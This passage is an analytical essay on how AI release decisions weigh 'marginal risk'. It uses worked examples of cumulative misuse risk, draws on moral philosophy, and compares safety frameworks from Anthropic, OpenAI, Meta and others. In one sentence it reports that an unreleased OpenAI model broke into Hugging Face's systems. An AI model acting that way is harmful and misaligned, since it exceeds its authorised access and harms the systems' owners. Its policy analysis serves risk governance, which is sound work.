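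A limit on how much each release can add doesn't limit the total, because nothing restricts the number of releases. If each release may add up to five successful attacks, ten developers releasing four models a year each could add 200 in one year without breaking the rule. A developer whose model would add eight could also release a weaker version first that adds four. The full model would then add only four more and pass, even though attackers would end up with the same model.

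A percentage limit would allow even faster growth. The first release raises the number from 20 to 24, an increase of 20%. If every release could add 20% to the current number, ten releases could raise it to about 124 (20 × 1.2¹⁰), because each increase makes the next permitted one larger.

The increases add up to the total growth only if nothing else changes between releases. Suppose companies improve their security after the fifth release and prevent 10 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded. If the later models still add 4 each, the ten increases add up to 40, but the total rises by only 30. Both figures are correct, because the 40 counts only the attacks the models added, while the 30 also accounts for the attacks that better security prevented.

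### Where the measurements do understate growth

The number of successful attacks can rise from 20 to 60 in different ways, and some measurements work for one way but not another. The table below compares three of these ways.

| | Each model is better than the last, and attackers use only the best | Each model helps with different attacks | The additional attacks need all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
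| Added by each model at its release | 4 | 4 | 0 for the first nine, 40 for the tenth |
| Sum of those increases | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Leave-one-out contribution after all ten releases | 0 for the first nine, 4 for the tenth | 4 | 40 |
| Sum of those contributions | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Tenth model alone, compared with no AI | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| All ten models, compared with no AI | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When attackers use only the best model, removing any of the first nine doesn't change the number of successful attacks. If the tenth is removed, attackers use the ninth and succeed 56 times instead of 60. An analyst who waited until all ten models were available and then added up the effects of removing each one would get 4, a tenth of the true growth of 40. Measuring each model at its release avoids this mistake, as would using Shapley shares, which range from 0.4 attacks for the first model to 11.7 for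 the tenth and add up to 40.

When the additional attacks need all ten models, the same sum counts each attack ten times. A limit per release would work better here, since it would block the last model and prevent all these attacks. However, it would treat only that model as dangerous, although the others are just as necessary.

Small increases can also go unrecorded because they are hard to detect. The first release raises the success rate from 2% to 2.4%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 21,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and trials of later releases would need even more. The total increase from all ten models, from 2% to 6%, is much easier to detect. A trial comparing people who have all ten models with people who have no AI would need fewer than 400 in each group.

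If evaluators treat "no significant difference" as zero, they may record zero for ten releases in a row while the number of successful attacks triples. It would be better to record their best estimate for each release, however uncertain. Some estimates would be too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel in the total.

Flaws in a trial can make an increase even harder to see. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%, because switching hides the difference between the drugs. An AI trial would have the same problem if people in the group without the new model secretly used it at home.

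Developers can also make their own contributions look small by counting a rival's model before its release. In the worked example, the developers of A and B each assume that the other's model will be released, and each finds that its own adds only 6 attacks. Both models would pass a limit of 10, though together they would add 36 attacks. Neither developer has predicted anything wrongly, since each model does add only 6 attacks when the other is available. If the regulator had counted only models already available, the first release would have added 30 attacks and failed.

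According to GovAI, Anthropic's May 2025 policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer was "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Measuring a release's added risk only against models already released would rule out appeals to a rival's upcoming model, but it would overstate the release's lasting effect if a rival released a similar model a week later.

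GovAI also expects honest mistakes to make the added risk look too small. A company may overestimate a competitor's model because it relies on the competitor's publicity, and underestimate that model's safeguards because some are secret. Both errors make the world without the company's own model look more dangerous than it is. Competitive pressure makes it less likely that anyone will look hard for these errors.

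Capability scores leave out growth in the number of users. Suppose a new model scores as well as an existing one, so evaluators conclude that it adds no risk. But the new model is free and heavily advertised, and each year 300 people use it to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have attempted. If 5% of them succeed, the model has added 15 successful attacks a year. GovAI makes this point mainly about accidents, such as bad health advice, where more users mean more people at risk. The point applies to misuse only if the new attackers would not have found the older model.

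### What a release decision can change

The best reason to judge a release by the risk it adds is that the decision can't change any other risk. When the tenth developer asks for permission, nine models are already available and 56 attacks a year already succeed. Refusing the tenth model prevents 4 of the 60 attacks that would otherwise succeed each year. If the other nine models are open-weight, nobody can withdraw them.

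In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for judging open-weight models by the risk they add. They proposed six steps: identify the threat, describe the risk without open models, describe the existing defenses, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the six showed that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet.

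When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps in early 2024, they reached different conclusions for different crimes. They judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found that open models added considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to show a particular person, and many such models ran on an ordinary phone. They also pointed out that people would keep misusing the image models already released, so withholding one more equally capable model would do little for victims. They thought it more practical to act against the distribution of versions tailored to make such images.

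Growth in total risk is not by itself evidence of a mistake. Suppose each successful attack costs $1 million and each of the ten models brings benefits worth $10 million a year. Each release then does $4 million of harm a year, for a net gain of $6 million. The ten releases together bring a net gain of $60 million a year, although the number of successful attacks has tripled. A regulator who blocked every release after the first to keep total risk down would have given up most of that gain.

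The result changes if attacks become more costly as they become more common. Suppose emergency teams can handle 40 successful attacks a year, and every attack beyond that costs $5 million because help arrives late. The fifth release brings the number to exactly 40. The sixth would add four attacks, doing $20 million of harm for $10 million of benefit, so a regulator who weighed one against the other would refuse it. A regulator with a fixed limit of 5 attacks per release would approve it like all the others. Judging releases one at a time can therefore stop the growth of total risk at a sensible point, but only if the regulator measures each release's harm at the current level of risk and weighs it against the benefits.

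Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps do not do this. They say the framework isn't a complete guide to release decisions, because it can't weigh benefits against risks. It also can't cover risks that nobody has thought of, or make companies coordinate when safety depends on several of them acting together.

When the baseline rises with each release, approving one model makes the next easier to approve, so a full account of a release's effect must include the later releases it makes possible. Suppose each model is better than the last and attackers use only the best, as in the first column of the table. If the regulator had refused the first model, the second would have added 8 attacks to the original 20 and the third would have added 12, both over the limit of 5. If developers had stuck to the models they planned, refusing the first would have prevented all 40 additional attacks,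 yet the regulator recorded its effect as 4. In practice, another developer would probably have offered a model that added similarly few attacks, so 40 is the most that refusing the first could have prevented.

### Parfit on sets of acts

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people go wrong when they judge an act only by its own effects. In one example, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the electric current through each of a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, so each torturer could say that he has hurt nobody, but the presses together cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

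In another of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference to whether the man died, but Parfit thought it absurd to say that neither had acted wrongly.

In the ten-release example, each release adds 4 break-ins with victims, which counts against it on any ordinary view of harm, so much of the example doesn't need Parfit's argument. His argument matters when a model's own contribution seems to be zero, either because the increase is tiny or because another model would have worked just as well.

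Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers a way to assess tiny contributions without judging sets of acts. Suppose a shop orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens die, but one in 25 leads the shop to order 25 more. On average, buying a chicken causes one death, which is reason enough to object to the purchase. Break-ins work similarly, since each attack either succeeds or fails. A model that raised the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point across 1,000 attacks a year would cause about one additional break-in per decade. No trial could detect so small an increase, but the additional break-in is an ordinary harm and belongs in the running total.

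Kagan's solution works less well when people could have misused another model instead. Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that a person may have good reason to think her act won't be the one that makes the difference, so its expected harm may be too small to count against it. A developer may be in this position if an equally good open-weight model is already available and well known. To fault that developer's release, one would have to judge the releases as a set, as Parfit did with acts.

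But Parfit did not think that everyone who adds to a set of harmful acts does wrong. In another example, X gives a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Y does it because the man is already dying. Parfit held that X alone harms the man, since Y would not have acted if X had not poisoned him.

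A developer who releases a useful model only because an equal one is already available for download resembles Y. Two developers who each release a model because they expect the other to do so are more like the two shooters. If either model alone would have caused all the harm, each developer can truthfully say that its release made no difference, but the harm would not have happened if both had held back. This is a further reason to leave expected releases out of the baseline, since the two developers can still prevent the harm together before either releases, whereas a model already released limits what a later developer can prevent.

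Frank Jackson took a different view in *Group Morality* (1987), arguing that a group can act wrongly although each of its members acts rightly. If a line of cars is traveling too fast and too close together, the drivers ought to slow down together, but one who braked alone would cause a crash. A developer who holds back alone does not cause that kind of harm, but may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. On Jackson's view, blaming single developers misses the problem, and the remedy is a rule that binds all of them.

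### Measuring and limiting the total

The same problem arises when engineers update AI models. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) is about checking that a new version of a model is not much worse than the old one at particular tasks. It points out that a series of small permitted losses can leave a model much worse than the original, and suggests three remedies: compare every version with a fixed reference, keep a budget for the total loss, or set a target for the whole series. Its experiments cover only single upgrades, so they don't show how well these remedies would work. For misuse, developers and regulators could use a fixed baseline, a shared budget, regular reassessment, or reports that give both the added and the total risk.

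In the example, the regulator could have stopped the growth at the second release by comparing a world with all the available models to a fixed baseline, a world without AI. Testing each new model alone against that baseline also works if each is better than the last, because the second model then adds 8 attacks, the third 12, and the tenth 40. But if the models help with different attacks, each adds 4 by this test however many others exist, and all ten pass.

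A limit on the total can also block models that add no risk. Suppose a careless developer releases an open-weight model that adds 20 successful attacks. Any later release would then fail a limit of 5 on the total, even if the new model had excellent safeguards and added no attacks. The Frontier Model Forum objects to permanently fixed standards partly for this reason. It argues that they could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide or international standards. The forum represents the companies such a limit would bind, but the objection is sound, because refusing a model that adds no attacks doesn't protect anyone.

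The forum also notes that fixed baselines go out of date. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine treatments, offers a partial answer to the corresponding problem in drug research. It recommends basing the permitted loss of benefit at least partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo, and not only on the latest comparison between two drugs. AI evaluators can avoid relying on old data by including a group without AI in a new trial. That group would face today's security, so evaluators would not mistake changes in defenses for effects of AI.

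With a shared budget, a regulator sets a limit on the total increase and lets developers use it up. If the limit were 20 additional attacks a year, the first five releases in the example would exhaust it. Developers might therefore hurry to release their models before the budget ran out. Giving each company its own yearly allowance would prevent the rush, but it would favor established companies over new ones. Selling the allowances would direct them to the models that earn the most, which may not be the ones that benefit society the most.

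An open-weight model would use its share of the budget permanently. Withdrawing a closed model could free its share, but if attackers use only the best model, withdrawing an older one prevents no attacks, so its developer should get nothing back. The regulator would have to work out how the models overlap and update that work with every release. It would also need authority over every important developer, since a company outside the system could use up everyone else's share of the budget.

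The risk of wrongly passing a model also grows with the number of tests. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a model that breaks the limit, and ten such models are tested, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* describes a standard solution of setting a total acceptable risk of error in advance and dividing it among the tests. Keeping the overall chance of a wrong pass to 5% would limit each of the ten tests to an error rate of 0.5%, which would require larger trials. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also advises leaving a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. A regulator could, for instance, stop approvals at 15 additional attacks when the real limit is 20.

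Regular reassessment is easier to introduce because nobody has to divide up an allowance. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers periodically review whether growth in models' abilities has changed the right threshold for release. Recent history supports this. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. By the autumn of 2026, people could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities to a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Fasano and colleagues judged that release a significant increase in risk, so at least some of the growth came in steps large enough to notice.

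A review of total risk may come too late for models that people have already downloaded. If a regulator reviewed the total once a year and developers released ten models in that time, the number of successful attacks would reach 60 before the first review. Releasing a model in stages leaves more time to react. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu helped write, the company first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access, and published the weights last. A review during the early stages could still have stopped the company from publishing the weights.

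Reviews meant to catch a rise in total risk can also miss it if each one accepts the current level as the new starting point. There can be good reasons to change a limit. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the acceptable level of risk depends on how much harm society can absorb, so better defenses might justify a higher limit and overstretched hospitals a lower one. To distinguish such reasons from habit, reviewers need to keep the original starting point on record and explain any change in the limit separately from the change in risk.

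A report should at least give both figures. For the sixth release in the example, these are the 4 successful attacks a year that the model adds to what is already available, and the 24 that all models together have added since the start. The second figure would help a government decide when to tighten the rules for everyone. The report should also list the models included in the baseline, so that two developers can't each treat the other's unreleased model as already available.

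No single developer can easily produce that figure, because it depends on every other company's models and on attackers who may use several of them. A public body such as AISI is better placed to produce it, and might not need a very large study. In the example, a trial with fewer than 400 people in each group could detect that all the models together had tripled the success rate. Experts would still have to estimate the number of attackers.

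## How developers and regulators use marginal risk

AI companies wrote most of the existing rules on marginal risk for themselves, in published policies called safety frameworks that state which risks require which safeguards. In October 2025, GovAI counted thirteen organizations with a framework, at least six of which referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors already offer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

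The frameworks mainly cover catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack. They would not have applied to the dating studio, because Anthropic handles ordinary fraud under a separate usage policy.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI found only a narrow exception for competitors' behavior. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only after consulting governments.

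Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the wording in a footnote, which applies if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its required safeguards, because the added risk "attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

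The same document used a fixed baseline to decide whether a model was dangerous in the first place. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic considered people with basic technical training, funding and up to a year to work. It compared what they could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic wanted to know how much risk the current generation of models was creating, though it admitted that the comparison was hard to make in practice.

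Using both baselines can allow a developer to weaken a model's safeguards once another model is available without them. In the worked example, model A adds 30 successful attacks a year compared with a world without AI, which might be enough to require strong safeguards. Once B is available without such safeguards, A adds only 6, and its developer could cite the footnote to weaken the safeguards that the fixed baseline had required.

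Version 2.2 also had a useful safeguard against small improvements adding up without a full test. Anthropic had to test a model fully if its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, was at least four times that of the last *fully tested* model. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth would require full tests (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), even though each increase was well below fourfold. Six months of accumulated improvements also triggered the tests.

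### The collective action argument

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Its reason is a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly by itself but the result is worse for everyone. Suppose each developer in the worked example would lose benefits equal to the harm from 10 successful attacks if it held back its model. If B's developer is going to release anyway, holding back A loses those benefits and prevents only 6 attacks. B's developer can reason the same way about A. Yet if both held back, they would prevent 36 attacks and lose benefits equal to the harm from 20.

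Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that a careful developer who paused alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is possible. In an earlier example, a model's availability prevented four attacks because its users would otherwise have chosen a more dangerous model. But the claim depends on where users would go and how much the lost research would have achieved, and Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate either. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

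Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. According to GovAI's history of the policy, the first version, in 2023, did include this warning, but only for an extreme emergency. Its readers therefore had good reason to think the commitments were firmer than they turned out to be.

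GovAI made its main criticisms before the rewrite, but several apply to the reasoning behind it. One is that a company can't easily tell how dangerous a competitor's model is. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It will usually know even less about a competitor's model. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

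GovAI also points out that strict safety standards can help a company commercially by attracting customers, partners and staff and by preparing it for future regulation. This would weaken the collective action argument. If the loss from holding back A were only as bad as 5 attacks, its developer should hold it back even if B's developer did not hold back B, because holding back A would prevent 6 attacks.

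A company that lowers its safeguards may also face more legal risk. GovAI gives the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mine's owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold every owner liable. A company that recognizes a danger, protects against it and later weakens the protection will also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. This gives Anthropic an incentive to disclose less about the risks of its models, even though it now promises to be candid about them, because its reports could be used against it in court.

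### What version 3.4 still promises

In some respects, version 3.4 is firmer than the 2025 footnote. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current safeguards whatever competitors do. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft. For more advanced weapons work, the policy's example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. None of the policy's four danger thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

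Other promises depend on what competitors do, and the two strongest apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their protections, delaying if necessary. More generally, when a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release.

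These promises do not cover the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which a competitor has an equally powerful model and weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. Both promises to delay also require clear or strong evidence, so neither applies when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

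Version 3.4 adds stricter disclosure rules. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. It published the first in February 2026. Each report must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. By "absolute" it appears to mean the risk from its own models, without subtracting the harm that competitors' models would have enabled anyway. If A's developer in the worked example made the same promise and considered A dangerous in its own right, it would have to say so, even though A adds only 6 attacks to a world with B. It would not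 have to estimate the total of 56 attacks, which also depends on B.

Further duties apply if Anthropic decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution. The report must then cover:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing better ones
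- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must approve it too. This improves on the 2025 footnote, which did not mention any special approval, by making it harder for two executives to decide alone that a competitor's carelessness justifies a dangerous release.

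The protection depends on how Anthropic interprets "high" risk and "a major role", which the policy doesn't define. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, so the officer could influence whether a decision needs anyone else's approval. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, so some could object to a doubtful interpretation. An outside review is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

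Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Version 3.4 of the policy requires the reports to give reasoning and conclusions about the level of risk, but not a number. Without numbers measured the same way each time, readers will find it hard to tell whether total risk has risen from one report to the next.

### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

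OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, did not mention competitors' models as a reason to change safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, added a section on marginal risk. It applies if another developer creates or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. As GovAI quotes the section, OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk if it:

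- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- shares information to support that claim

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the conditions in much the same way.

The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 30%. If the other conditions allowed it, OpenAI could lower its own to 31%, but no further. If the competitor followed the same rule, it could not then cite OpenAI as a reason to go below 30%, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be better. So companies that follow the rule can weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly better than the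 weakest developer's, but they can't use each other's reductions to justify going lower. Anthropic's 2025 footnote set no such limit.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is harder to apply, because a company first has to decide how large an increase is "meaningful". In the worked example, suppose A's safeguards prevent it from adding any attacks while B is available, and removing them would add 6. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify whether 6 more attacks on top of 50 would be acceptable. It also doesn't limit the combined increase from several separate adjustments.

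OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards without good evidence about a competitor. Anthropic's promises to delay a powerful model apply only when it has good evidence, so without that evidence it is free to go ahead. Since both companies will often lack this evidence, OpenAI's rule is the more cautious on this point.

OpenAI may soon change its rule. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the framework dates from 2023 (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

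In the meantime, OpenAI has kept using the old thresholds. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. OpenAI concluded that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks for them without step-by-step human direction. That conclusion doesn't depend on what other models can do, so Astra would be at the Critical level even if competitors had equally capable models. Competitors' models could affect only the safeguards OpenAI requires for Astra, and OpenAI said Astra needed stronger ones.

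OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

### When a thief could download an equal model

Google DeepMind uses the comparison mainly to decide how well to protect a model from theft. Its February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted them too. GovAI found that Google DeepMind had removed that sentence by September 2025. The newer version still allowed the company to lower a model's security if the model's abilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks.

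Deciding how well to protect a model from theft is one of the better uses of marginal risk. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a criminal has little reason to steal a closed one. The case for relaxing security is weaker if the other model is also closed but easier to steal. That model may not have been stolen yet, and its developer could soon improve its security. A company that relaxed its own security in the meantime could have its model stolen, and it can't take back a stolen copy.

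The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments companies can adopt to help show they comply with the AI Act, seems to make a similar distinction. According to GovAI, it allows companies to use open models as the baseline for security against theft. It is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring.

It is reasonable to treat the two differently because someone able to steal a model from a leading developer probably also knows which open-weight models are available, while many ordinary users do not. In an earlier example, A added 6 successful attacks a year when every attacker knew about B, but 18 when only half of them did. Weakening the refusals in a famous chatbot could therefore help many people who would never have found the open-weight alternative.

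### "Existing tools" at Microsoft and Amazon

Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft assesses how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", which explicitly include open-weight models. Each capable open-weight release therefore raises the baseline and makes Microsoft's next model look less dangerous. Microsoft would attribute 6 additional attacks to A if B is open-weight. If B is closed, the number depends on whether Microsoft counts B as an available tool.

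In its framework from the same month, Amazon considers whether a model gives attackers material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". It applies this test to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon does not say whether the phrase includes other companies' models, though GovAI thinks it might. An evaluator who compared A only with internet search would find 30 additional attacks, while one who counted B as an existing tool would find 6.

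Amazon could remove the ambiguity by listing the tools it has in mind. This would matter for a model like Amazon Ergo, which scored close to the best open-weight model on general ability in December 2026. Such a model might give an attacker a great deal more help than internet search, but very little more than the models people could already download.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's February 2025 framework set the strictest test for finding a model too dangerous. Meta described threat scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of them, meaning that the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". This is the but-for test of causation discussed earlier, and it fails in the same way when two equivalent models exist.

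Suppose the scenario is more than 40 successful attacks a year. The table uses the totals from the worked example and adds a second scenario for comparison.

| Scenario | Already available | Attacks without A | Attacks with A | Does A meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 attacks | No AI | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| More than 40 attacks | B | 50 | 56 | No |
| More than 52 attacks | B | 50 | 56 | Yes |

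When both models are available, removing only one would not prevent the first scenario, because attackers could use the other. Neither model uniquely enables the scenario, so the test gives no reason to restrict either one, even though the scenario would not occur if neither were available.

The result of a marginal risk test depends on the order in which models are assessed. If developers compare a new model only with those already available, the first model of its kind meets the test for marginal risk, and its developer holds it back. The second developer then faces the same situation and has to hold back too. The test works as long as everyone follows it, but one careless release exempts every later equivalent model. It also fails if two developers assess their models at the same time and each assumes the other will release.

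In the scenario of more than 52 attacks, model A meets the test because it raises the total from 50 to 56. This would justify holding A back, but model B contributes just as much and would have met the test instead if it had come second.

Even with only one model, the wording is hard to apply to risks. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in a given year without a model and a 30% chance with it. Removing the model would cut the risk by two thirds, but nobody could say that the catastrophe "would not occur" without the model, since it still might. GovAI found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

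Meta could avoid the problem with equivalent models by asking whether the scenario would occur if *no* model of similar ability were available. Both A and B would then meet the test. As with any fixed baseline, though, Meta might hold back a useful model and prevent only 6 attacks, because people would use the other model.

One company's test can also affect another's. GovAI notes that Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, and that this might lead Meta to release them with fewer safeguards. If Meta published such a model's weights because an equivalent already existed, Microsoft would include that model in its own baseline.

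### Distance from the best closed models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Zhipu published in November 2026, bases the level of scrutiny for an open-weight model on its marginal risk. Models that exceed the best closed ones need the intensive testing described earlier, outside audits and continued monitoring. Models well below the best closed ones need only simplified tests and self-regulation by companies and the open-source community.

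This saves effort, but it also means that a model of a given ability gets less testing as closed models improve. Suppose an open-weight model would raise the number of successful attacks from 20 to 40 a year among people who can't get past the safeguards of any closed model. If the best closed model is slightly weaker, the open-weight model gets the most intensive testing. If closed models are far ahead by its release, it gets only simplified tests. The open-weight model would add 20 attacks a year in either case, because these attackers can't use the closed models.

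The framework partly makes up for this with "red lines", which are outcomes it defines as unacceptable in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Low marginal risk can justify simplified tests, but a developer should still suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line and reassess it. However, simplified tests are more likely to miss such a model.

The framework also recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Developers should judge an open-weight model by the most a well-funded group could get it to do after further training. One expert team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone, including people who lack the skills to do this themselves. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model with good monitoring might therefore be too dangerous to release openly.

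Below the red lines, developers can publish a model fully if the remaining risk, including the risk from altered versions, is broadly acceptable. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures, they should restrict access or release the model in stages. They should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the tools a model can use or the way they release it. This prevents them from relying on an old assessment after several modest changes. For risk that grows across many releases, the framework recommends the periodic reviews discussed earlier but doesn't set a limit on that growth.

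### At least as safe as existing systems

The European transport principle mentioned earlier is stricter, since it forbids a new system to be more dangerous than the state of the art. GovAI calls it GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". "Globally" suggests that the principle applies to the system as a whole, so a new railway could presumably be slightly worse in one respect if it made up for this in others.

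Applying the principle to AI requires deciding what counts as the system. If the system is a single model, A passes when B is already available, because either model alone leads to 50 successful attacks. If the system is everything attackers can use, A fails, because adding it raises the total from 50 to 56.

Under the first reading, total risk can grow without limit. Ten models that help with different attacks could each be as safe as the last, yet together triple the number of successful attacks. This is less of a problem for trains, because new ones usually replace old ones. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer withdrawing its old closed model when it releases a new one.

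The second reading would stop the total from growing if regulators could enforce it on everyone. It would also block a model with enormous benefits if that model added one attack. None of the AI frameworks is that strict. Anthropic and OpenAI require more disclosure than the others when they rely on marginal risk, but neither sets a numerical limit on how much risk a series of releases may add.

The table below compares the rules. Its entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the EU describe the texts GovAI examined in October 2025. Later versions may differ; Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A dash means GovAI mentions no such provision.

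| Rule | Baseline | When the comparison matters | Disclosure | Limit on cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Competitors' models; for advanced chemical and biological weapons, for example, the best AI of 2023 | Extra duties if industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk | Significant absolute risk; comparison with competitors, benefits and efforts to encourage regulation | None, but regular reports cover all its public models |
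| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025, under revision) | A competitor's model without comparable safeguards | The competitor's model has High or Critical capability | Any lowering of safeguards, with evidence that they remain stronger than the competitor's | No "meaningful" increase from an adjustment; no limit on a series |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Publicly available models with weaker security | Setting security against theft | — | — |
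| Microsoft (February 2025) | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Judging how dangerous a model is | — | — |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Judging whether a model reaches a weapons or cyberattack threshold | — | — |
| Meta (February 2025) | The world without this particular model | Judging whether a model reaches the critical threshold | — | — |
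| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Open models | Setting security against theft | — | — |
| Open-weight framework (November 2026) | The best closed models and existing tools | Deciding how thoroughly to test | Model documentation, and the uncertainty in risk estimates | None, but developers should review the trend periodically |
| European transport principle | The existing state of the art | Introducing a new system | — | No increase, if it covers all systems together |
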